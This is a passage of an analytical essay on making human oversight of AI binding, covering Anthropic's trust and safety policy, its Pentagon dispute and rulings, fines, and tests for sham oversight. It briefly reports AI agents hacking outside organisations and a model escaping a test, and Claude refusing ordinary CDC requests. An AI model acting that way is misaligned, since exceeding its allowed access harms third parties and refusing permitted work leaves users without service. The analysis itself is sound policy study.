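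The trust's weakness is that its main power, electing directors, is slow and indirect. If Anthropic's safety team objected on a Monday to a release the chief executive planned for Friday, Class T shares would not let the trustees forbid it. The trustees could elect different directors, who could then instruct or replace the chief executive, but the model would be out by then. Directors the trustees elect can also disagree with them. The threat of losing control of the board may still make managers cautious before the trustees act.

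Shareholders can change the trust's powers if a large enough majority agrees. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, as of November 2025 this required either at least 75 percent of the founders' voting stock or 85 percent of all voting power. The site used a language model to check this against Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which is weaker evidence than the certificate itself, and Anthropic may have renegotiated the terms since. If the terms still hold, and if seven founders held equal stakes, at least six would have to agree to use the first route. Shareholders with slightly more than 15 percent of all votes could block the second.

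These supermajorities are much harder to obtain than a vote of OpenAI's two overlapping boards. OpenAI has to give a public official in California advance notice of a change, but it may not need anybody's permission. Anthropic needs the permission of many shareholders, all of whom stand to gain if the company puts profit first. Requiring a supermajority makes it less likely that enough of them will agree to a change, but it doesn't remove their conflict of interest.

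In June, Anthropic (2026) submitted a draft registration for a public offering. A listing would probably make 85 percent of the votes harder to assemble, because it would spread the shares among thousands of investors, and many small shareholders never vote. It would not affect the founders' route, and public investors may put more pressure on the directors. OpenAI is reportedly planning a listing too, and Not For Private Gain calls on it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive one.

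### Safety policies and the price of a firm promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy illustrates the commitment problem better than the trust does. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that no longer promised a pause regardless of what competitors did.

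The company that made the promise was able to withdraw it, and did so at about the time when keeping it might have started to hurt the company. There is a reasonable case for the change, since the world may be no safer if one careful developer stops and careless ones carry on. But that was just as true in 2023, and the promise had value because it was meant to hold even when stopping was expensive.

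A legislature can discourage developers from breaking such a policy by fining those that do, as California does under a law called SB 53. But if developers still write the policy themselves, fines give them a reason to promise less. The group Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did this. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to the group, the new framework omits several commitments in the older Preparedness Framework, such as stopping further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and largely covers models that OpenAI releases rather than those it uses internally.

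The older framework remains in force, so OpenAI hasn't abandoned those commitments. But OpenAI can be penalised for breaking a promise in the new document, which contains fewer promises. The Preparedness Framework hasn't changed since April 2025, although OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year. It still doesn't mention that the committee can stop a release.

### Pauses that management can end

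Both companies have recently slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 to harden its infrastructure. It held back some larger training runs for longer, then restarted the biggest on 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI set those requirements itself and judged whether it had met them.

Kobie reports that Anthropic refused to release Claude Mythos to the public and offered access only to approved organisations.

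Neither company had to take these measures, and idle computers and unsold models are expensive, so the measures are some evidence that the people in charge take the risks seriously. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. The measures are weak commitments, because the company that chose them can also end them. If Anthropic had opened Mythos to everybody the day after a competitor released a much better model, people would have been disappointed, but probably nobody would have had grounds to sue.

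A company could make a pause binding fairly easily. Before pausing, it could write down what had to improve and let someone else, such as Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's committee, decide whether those improvements had been made. The company could not then restart just because waiting had become inconvenient.

### Evaluators inside the building

The three researchers wanted OpenAI to bring in outside auditors, who would know far more than most outsiders. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly committed the company on 12 September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. Altman's commitment is also a promise by OpenAI about its own conduct, so it has the same weakness as the pauses.

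Even if OpenAI keeps the promise, an evaluator with an employee's access has no more authority over a release than an ordinary employee. If METR's staff concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, they could tell OpenAI so, but OpenAI could still release it the same day. A government bank examiner, by contrast, reports to an agency that can order the bank to stop what it is doing.

On the five-step scale, this is advice. It would be worth more than most advice if the evaluators were free to publish it, because a damning public report would raise C, the cost of going ahead, and give legislators and attorneys general facts they could hardly discover themselves. But a developer that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also stop, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient.

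OpenAI has a committee that can stop a release but apparently has no staff of its own. It has also promised access to evaluators, who would learn a great deal about its models but couldn't stop a release. OpenAI could agree that if an embedded evaluator objects to a release in writing, the model won't go out unless the committee hears the evaluator in person, approves the release and sends its reasons to the attorney general. The evaluators would still have no veto, but the company could no longer ignore their objections without the committee's agreement. If OpenAI wrote this rule into its memorandum with California, it couldn't drop the rule by itself to release a valuable model.

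## Binding a deployer through its supplier

A company that refuses to bind itself may still depend on a supplier that can bind it. For example, the supplier of a delivery company's fraud-detection program could insist that a reviewer's refusal to dismiss a courier be final. The supplier gains nothing from the dismissal, so it doesn't share a manager's reason for wanting it, but it does want to keep the delivery company as a customer.

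A provider has three main ways to keep a human in charge at a customer. It can write a use restriction into the contract, train the model to refuse certain tasks, or withdraw its service.

| | Use restriction | Trained refusal | Withdrawal of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider can see | Requests that reach its servers, but not what the customer does with the answers | It doesn't need to see anything | Only what the customer's requests or records reveal |
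| What it can stop | Nothing directly, though it can sue or end the contract | Tasks that the model recognises as forbidden | All use of the model, including harmless use |
| If the customer runs the model on its own machines | The contract still applies, but breaches are hard to discover | The refusals still work, unless the customer retrains the model | The old copy keeps running without support or new versions |
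| If the customer changes supplier | The restriction no longer matters | The new model has its own refusals, or none | The threat is empty |

A contract can forbid managers from reversing a reviewer's refusal to approve a dismissal, which is exactly the protection the courier needs. But the provider would see only a fraud score leaving its server, so it would also need the right to inspect the company's records. Training the model to refuse certain requests would not require inspections, but the model can react only to what a request contains. If the provider trained it not to draft dismissal letters without a reviewer's approval, a manager could get the letter by falsely typing that the reviewer had approved it.

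Withdrawing service is most effective as a threat. A provider is unlikely to cut off a paying customer over one courier's case, though it might over a hundred.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic's work for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how much of this control a provider can lose. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the details.

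The commercial version of Claude has trained refusals, software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before using.

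The department's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Lin calls this policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had connected Claude to a weapon that fires by itself, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the press, if at all.

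Only the limit on autonomous warfare is about keeping a human in charge, and even that limit doesn't make an overseer's refusal binding. If an analyst rejected a target and her commander approved it anyway, a human would still have made the decision, so the department would presumably have kept to the contract.

### From "all lawful uses" to a blacklist

The department accepted these limits for about two years. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment of Claude, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

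In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave his department 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. The memorandum also stated that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had raised the subject at a meeting in December 2025 and wanted the department to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. Lin treats this as an offer of flexibility. Michael had earlier described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The arrangement would have put the power to grant a waiver outside the deploying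 organisation. That makes sense for a dismissal that can wait a week, but an officer under fire can't wait for a supplier's permission.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Lin points out that the two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

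Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Late the same day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

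On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin heard the other case in San Francisco, and on 26 March she issued an injunction suspending the president's order, the ban on contractors and the designation before her. She wrote that if the department was worried about security, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation.

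On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a risk. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that the company couldn't do this, the government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a later version. Michael's friendly email of 4 March also weakened the government's case.

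A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes. The one Lin applied covers sabotage by "an adversary", whereas the D.C. Circuit's covers "any person" who may manipulate a product. But the courts also read the same events differently. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its speech. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute didn't authorise the designation.

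The Washington ruling matters to any provider that trains refusals into its models, because the majority counted Claude's refusals as evidence of risk. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. In one example from the litigation, Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Lin saw this as an ordinary fault that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix. The Washington judges reasoned more broadly that a supplier able to build in restrictions might build in ones the department doesn't want. On that reasoning, trained refusals, the control that works best on a customer's own machines, are also the control most likely to get a provider excluded.

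Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

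Anthropic has defeated one designation, but the department can still use the other to keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lawyers are advising contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Even a complete victory would not have given Anthropic a say over military operations. Lin's ruling doesn't require the department to buy from Anthropic or accept either of the company's limits, and the department can still lawfully end its contracts with the company. Anthropic had not asked the courts for more than this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Outlook Business reported that the department was already phasing Claude out and meant to finish by 30 September.

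### Should a vendor have a say?

The department argues that military decisions should rest with the president because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. After the April decision Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted by MeriTalk). Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) adds that if every supplier attached its own moral code to its products, one might refuse a surveillance operation, another a particular war, and a third any use in a certain country. An elected government might then be unable to carry out a lawful policy that its voters had chosen.

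Commanders also need to know before an operation whether their equipment will work. The D.C. Circuit cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's restrictions covered an operation already under way, which left the department unsure whether it could rely on Claude. In what appears to be the same episode, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude when talking to another contractor. Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection, but a commander might reasonably not want to depend on such assurances. And if Anthropic drew its limits in the wrong place, the department had no neutral body to appeal to.

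Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. On weapons, it argued that it knew how its own models fail, and that they were not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake would do. Similarly, an aircraft maker that knows its wings ice over may refuse to sell the plane for winter flying, even to a customer who is legally allowed to fly in winter.

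It argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up. A government may already hold someone's travel records, purchases and messages, each obtained lawfully. Until recently it had too few analysts to combine these records for millions of people, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. A use can therefore be lawful only because nobody has considered forbidding it. Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on human judgement in autonomous weapons, is a policy that the department can rewrite. Rosen argues that the gaps in the law predate this dispute and that contracts can't fill them.

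The democratic objection would be very strong against a supplier that approved each operation, because that supplier would share command of the military. It is weaker against a supplier that names two limits before signing, since the government can buy from another. Anthropic mostly set its limits in advance, although phone calls for exceptions would have moved it closer to sharing command. The "elected government" also includes Congress. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the department decides, at least at first, what the law permits, so it interprets its own limits as deployer.

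### When rivals sell without the limit

OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic refused. According to Rosen, it also reportedly obtained safeguards: restrictions on mass domestic surveillance, a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons, deployment only in the cloud, and security-cleared engineers working inside the Pentagon.

OpenAI's contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether these safeguards forbid anything the law allows. If they do, the department gave OpenAI something close to what it had blacklisted Anthropic for demanding; otherwise, they add little to the law. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a reported internal memo that Lin's ruling quotes, though he was writing about a rival that had just won the department's business.

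The practical safeguards may matter more than the wording. OpenAI might be able to see how the military uses its model, depending on who runs the cloud. Engineers on site could also notice misuse that Anthropic would have missed.

According to Open Magazine, the department also made agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI in 2026. Under Hegseth's January order, those contracts should contain the "any lawful use" clause too.

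A customer will tolerate a restriction only while it costs less than switching programs. Suppose the delivery company would save 50,000 euros a year by overruling its reviewers, and moving to another program would cost 200,000. The company will keep to the restriction if it expects to replace the program within four years anyway. If a competitor without the restriction offers to pay for the move, the company has no financial reason to stay.

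Claude was hard for the department to replace. The Week reports that it was deeply embedded in the department's systems and that the military kept using it in the bombing of Iran after the blacklisting. But the department still planned to stop using Claude about seven months after the ultimatum expired.

A powerful customer can also make it more expensive for a supplier to refuse its demands. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its agreement with the department. A smaller supplier might not survive such a loss. Lin's ruling made such threats less credible, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling restored some of their credibility. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according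 to Law360.

Anthropic's refusal still forced a public argument about both limits, and it may be part of the reason OpenAI's reported safeguards cover the same two subjects. But Anthropic can't keep a human in charge of a weapon that runs on another company's model.

If all the leading developers insisted on the same limits, the department would find it much harder to escape them by switching suppliers. But the democratic objection would also be at its strongest, because a handful of companies would be deciding what an elected government may do. A statute would avoid both problems, because it would bind the department whichever company it bought from, and elected legislators would have written it.

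## Enforcement: detection, penalties and incentives

A statute that forbids a deployer to overrule its reviewers will still fail if breaking it pays. Let G be what a company gains by overruling them, p the chance that an authority catches and punishes it, and F the penalty. A company that cares only about money will overrule its reviewers when

G > pF

Suppose the delivery company earned 6 million euros a year by routinely overruling its reviewers, far more than it could gain from one courier. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, as amended and reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the company's turnover is 2 billion euros, the fine could reach 60 million. With a fine of that size, overruling becomes unprofitable once p exceeds 10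 percent.

But 60 million is the maximum fine. If the regulator fines the company 3 million, the company still comes out 3 million ahead, even if it is certain to be caught. Under Article 99, authorities should consider, as appropriate, what the offender gained, whether it acted intentionally and how far it cooperated. An authority that did so would be unlikely to set a fine below the company's gain, G, but it would first have to work out G, mostly from the company's own books.

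The 10 percent threshold also assumes a new fine every year. If the company overrules its reviewers for five years, gains 30 million and then faces a single fine of 60 million, p has to exceed 50 percent over the whole period for the fine to deter it. A fine also requires that somebody notices the overruling, an authority takes up the case and its decision survives an appeal. If each step succeeds half the time, p is 12.5 percent. Success on appeal is particularly doubtful under the AI Act, since Article 26 doesn't expressly forbid a manager to reverse a reviewer's refusal.

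For some deployers F is much smaller. Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendment extended this limit to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A firm with a turnover of 20 million euros therefore risks a fine of up to 600,000 euros. Each member state decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined, so an employment office that forbids its advisers to change the computer's result may face no fine.

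### Costs that the formula leaves out

A regulator or court may order a company to stop using a system, which can hurt more than a fine if the business depends on that system. Damages can also be large. If 500 wrongly dismissed couriers each recovered 20,000 euros, the company would owe 10 million euros, more than it gained in a year. Bad publicity matters most to a company whose customers or workers can easily go elsewhere.

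All of these consequences also depend on detection, so raising the probability of detection, p, makes each of them more likely, whereas raising the maximum fine changes only the fine, F.

The formula also treats the company as one person, but the manager who reverses a refusal may earn a bonus for meeting his targets while the shareholders pay the fine, perhaps years after he has left. Article 99 fines the "operator", which here means the company. Even a modest personal fine, or a ban on managing staff, might deter him when a much larger company fine would not. However, a personally liable manager may be afraid to correct an obviously mistaken refusal, so personal liability works best where the company can appeal to someone outside it.

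### Spotting sham oversight

Outsiders rarely see an organisation overrule its human overseers, so inspectors have to rely on records and tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes indicators of effective review for people who supervise AI in software security, and most of these indicators would work for couriers too.

The most direct evidence of overruling is a log that records each refusal and what happened to the case afterwards. If managers reversed 40 of the 50 refusals that cost the company most and none of the other 200, they would struggle to give an innocent explanation. A log with few reversals is harder to interpret. Reviewers may have stopped refusing because they expect to be reversed, in which case reversals fall while oversight gets worse. An inspector should look for a sudden drop in refusals and ask what happened that month. A manager can also keep reversals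 out of the log by phoning the reviewer before she decides.

Logs can also disappear. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in August 2026 for conduct between 2018 and 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left from those years by the time of the fine.

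Review times exposed Cigna's bulk refusals, and Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available. But a median can hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each of 51 files and two seconds on each of 49 others has a median of 20 minutes. Leaving a file open during lunch also inflates its recorded time. An inspector needs the full distribution of times and some sign of what the reviewer did, such as whether she opened the location data.

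Override rates are more useful for proving that review has failed than for proving that it works. Ghanem argues that somebody who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing. But overriding some recommendations doesn't prove that somebody is reviewing them. If 60 of the delivery company's 600 weekly recommendations are wrong, reviewers who reject 60 files at random will match the error rate and catch about six of the mistakes. A company that knows inspectors compare override rates with error rates could give its reviewers a quota of rejections.

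Planting mistakes in the reviewers' files tests them more directly. A reviewer who catches only half of such errors has a 1 in 32 chance of catching five out of five, so even a short test is informative. However, the planted errors may be easier than the machine's own. Ghanem measures this with a ratio:

ρ = (share of the machine's own errors that the reviewer misses) / (share of planted errors that she misses)

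If she misses 20 percent of the planted errors but 60 percent of the machine's own, ρ is 3, and the test greatly overstates how well she catches the machine's errors. This can happen when she reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view and so comes to overlook the same things it does. Planting mistakes the system has actually made, like the one about the tower blocks, would help.

Even then, the test measures the overseer's attention, not her authority, because no manager minds if she rejects the dismissal of a fictitious courier. To test her authority, an inspector would have to plant a bad recommendation that management strongly wants to approve, tell nobody, and see whether her refusal stands. The inspector would also need a way to stop the action before it hurt anybody.

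Under Article 99, giving an authority misleading information carries a maximum fine of 7.5 million euros or 1 percent of turnover, which is 20 million for the delivery company. Suppose the company has broken the law and an inspector asks for its log. It risks a fine of 60 million if it hands over the real log, and 80 million if it forges one and the inspector finds out. With fines at the maximum, the company can expect to pay less by forging the log unless the chance of discovery is above 75 percent. Authorities can reduce this incentive by giving a large discount on the fine to companies that hand over the real log. They can also presume that a review never happened if the company can't produce a record of it, much as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber.

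### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes possible tests of oversight, ranging from simple checklists to full experiments. A checklist might ask whether overseers know about automation bias and have had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap to run, but a company could meet every item even if its overseers caught none of the system's errors.

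In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and correct them. This comes much closer to what the AI Act is meant to achieve, but it requires specialists and a lot of money, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. It's also unclear when to repeat the experiment, for instance whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff. Some errors are hard to count because people disagree about which outputs are unfair.

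Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. But a well-organised sham would clearly pass the checklist, so a random sample of companies should probably face experiments however good their paperwork looks. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept a justification the company made up afterwards.

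Checklists are better suited than experiments to finding out who can overrule a reviewer, which the paper doesn't address. An auditor can read the staff rules, check the software permissions and list everyone who can reverse a refusal. An experiment that ended when the reviewer clicked "reject" would not identify any of these people.

### Penalties written into contracts

A contract can set a penalty without a regulator. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models how large a penalty courts would enforce if the penalty's purpose were to keep human oversight effective. Andreas Bauer, who wrote the paper, runs a compliance advisory firm.

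In the model, a customer can't see whether a provider still employs people capable of catching the AI's mistakes. The provider can offer evidence by promising to pay a large penalty if the AI fails and nobody steps in, since a provider without capable people would have to pay too often. But the customer can't prove every failure. If a failure costs her 100,000 euros and she can prove half of them, the penalty has to be 200,000 euros to cover her losses on average. In general, the penalty must be at least 1/θ times the loss, where θ is the chance of proving a failure. The model assumes that θ falls when the checker relies on the same underlying AI model as the system it checks. If this overlap lowers θ by 40 percent, from 0.8 to 0.48, the penalty has to be about 2.1 times the loss.

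Courts often refuse to enforce a penalty far above the actual loss. Since 2015, English courts have allowed one that is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that keeping capable human overseers could count as such an interest, but that a court would recognise it only where the penalties people expect are large enough to make the provider's promise convincing. The law then depends partly on what people expect of it. Let m be the multiple of the loss that they expect courts to enforce, S(m) the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough, and λ the most that courts will add to the actual loss. The multiple that courts enforce on average is

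D(m) = 1 + λS(m)

For England, Bauer sets λ at 3. If people expect courts to enforce 1.5 times the loss, almost no promise is convincing, and courts enforce only about 1.03 times the loss on average. Expectations then fall to 1, which is plain compensation. If people expect twice the loss, courts enforce about 2.4 times, and expectations rise until they settle at 4. The tipping point between these outcomes is about 1.77. Plain compensation is always a possible outcome, and in the model it is the only one in the United States and Austria, where courts add little or nothing.

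Insurance can determine which outcome a country gets. In January 2026, new exclusions for generative AI reduced providers' cover. If providers go long enough without being able to afford promises above the tipping point, the enforceable multiple falls to 1 and stays there even after insurers restore the cover.

Computer-checked proofs establish the core of this argument, including that such a collapse doesn't reverse itself in the basic model. They don't prove the legal assumption, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question. He chose the figures from legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them statistically, and the tipping point ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2 across his alternative versions. Companies could avoid the problem by drafting the penalty as a price adjustment, which the English rule doesn't cover.

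The bigger limitation for the courier is that the penalty goes to the provider's customer, here the delivery company. If the company's own manager reverses a refusal, the company has nobody to sue. The penalty would protect the courier if the company owed it to someone who wanted refusals to stand, such as a union that collected 50,000 euros for each reversal. The union would still have to find out about the reversals and persuade a court that 50,000 euros was proportionate.

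### Who can act

| Who | How they might learn of an overruling | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Complaints, inspections, company records | Impose fines and order changes | Few staff for many companies |
| Attorney general | Complaints, investigations, agreements with the company | Sue on the public's behalf | May have other priorities |
| Court | Evidence from the two sides | Award damages or order the company to stop | Has to wait for somebody to sue |
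| Union or works council | Similar complaints from many workers | Bargain, complain, sometimes sue | Can't impose a fine |
| Whistleblower | Sees it happen | Inform any of the others | Risks her career |

In the EU, national authorities will enforce the AI Act's rules for deployers. They can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Member states had to name a contact point by August 2025, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found only eight of the 27 on the European Commission's list in March 2026.

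The Commission itself supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of these powers is an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The case does not concern overruled reviewers. It isn't clear that the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, since the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026) excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market.

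An individual courier would struggle to detect that a manager had overruled a reviewer. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025). The courier might learn from the explanation that a fraud score counted against him, but the company could leave out the reviewer's refusal, arguing that it was not a main element of the manager's decision.

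A union may notice patterns that a single courier can't see. If 30 couriers lose their jobs over deliveries to the same few tower blocks, the union may spot the mapping problem before the company does. According to CNIL, the Uber case began in 2020 with a collective complaint from a French human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AI Act lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, so a country could give works councils the right to inspect every reversal without waiting for new EU legislation.

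The reviewer herself is usually the best-informed witness. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to breaches of that Act. If she reports a breach and the company then dismisses her, the company has to prove that it had another reason. Data protection officers have less protection in this respect, because they may have to prove the company's motive themselves. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a law, which might include routinely reversing every refusal. A reviewer who reports a single reversal that no law forbids has a weaker claim to protection.

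California's SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks at developers of frontier AI models. They can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer is creating a specific and substantial danger or violating SB 53. A safety researcher who only thinks management was wrong to overrule her may not be protected.

### When somebody signs without control

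If a courier sues over a wrongful dismissal, a court may have to decide whose fault it was. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that the person who signed a decision did not necessarily control it. Her abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), compares Spanish and French law and gives four conditions for effective control. The reviewer must have the relevant information, understand how the system works, have a real possibility of contradicting it, and have effective power to intervene.

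A reviewer with four minutes per file who signs a mistaken dismissal probably lacks the first and third conditions. The reviewer who spotted the tower blocks met the first three but lacked effective power, because her manager could reverse her decision. A court has to ask who controlled the conditions that mattered, which in the tower-block case was plainly the manager. Silva Urdaneta doesn't conclude that liability automatically passes to the deployer or the provider.

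The courier also has to prove that the poor oversight caused his loss. If nobody reviewed his file properly, he can only argue that a good reviewer might have saved his job. Some courts compensate people for a lost chance. If a proper review had a 60 percent chance of saving his job, and losing it cost him 20,000 euros, he might receive 12,000. His case is much easier if a reviewer did refuse, because her written reasons show what would have happened if the manager had not intervened. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to prefer reviewers who never refuse anything, since they leave no such evidence.

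In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make these cases easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* records no successor. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement a revised Product Liability Directive, which also helps claimants obtain evidence and presumes a defect or causation in some complex cases. But it covers defective products that cause harm such as injury or property damage, so it does not help a courier who lost his wages because a manager ignored a reviewer.

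### The sanctions so far

Regulators have occasionally punished companies for leaving humans out of decisions. The fine of nearly 825 million euros against Uber is by far the largest of the known cases, and almost three times the Dutch authority's previous record of 290 million, also against Uber (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The authority found that software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent removals. It also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters report published by Euronext.

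Italy's data protection authority has fined the delivery company Foodinho, a subsidiary of Glovo, twice. The first fine, of 2.6 million euros, was partly for having no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention, according to Eurofound. The second, of 5 million euros, was again for failing to provide human intervention, as well as for secret location tracking and other violations, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The violations affected about 35,000 riders, so the second fine came to roughly 140 euros per rider. Foodinho chose to pay a reduced amount rather than contest it, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre. The repeat violation suggests that the first fine was too small to deter the company, or that complying was expensive.

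In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company 492,000 euros after software had rejected credit card applications without human involvement. According to datenschutz notizen, the fine was for failing to give the applicants a meaningful explanation. It still ranks 253rd among the 3,059 fines for all kinds of violations in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, so more than nine in ten were no larger. A fine of that size would equal about a twelfth of the 6 million euros that the delivery company gains in a year.

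None of these companies was penalised for overruling a reviewer, and there appears to be no public record of a regulator fining anyone for that. This is unsurprising, since so few laws forbid it. The fines give companies a reason to add a human to the process, but not to accept that person's refusal.

Article 99 requires member states to report their AI Act fines to the Commission every year. Deployers' duty of human oversight has been postponed until December 2027, so these reports cannot include fines for breaching it before then.
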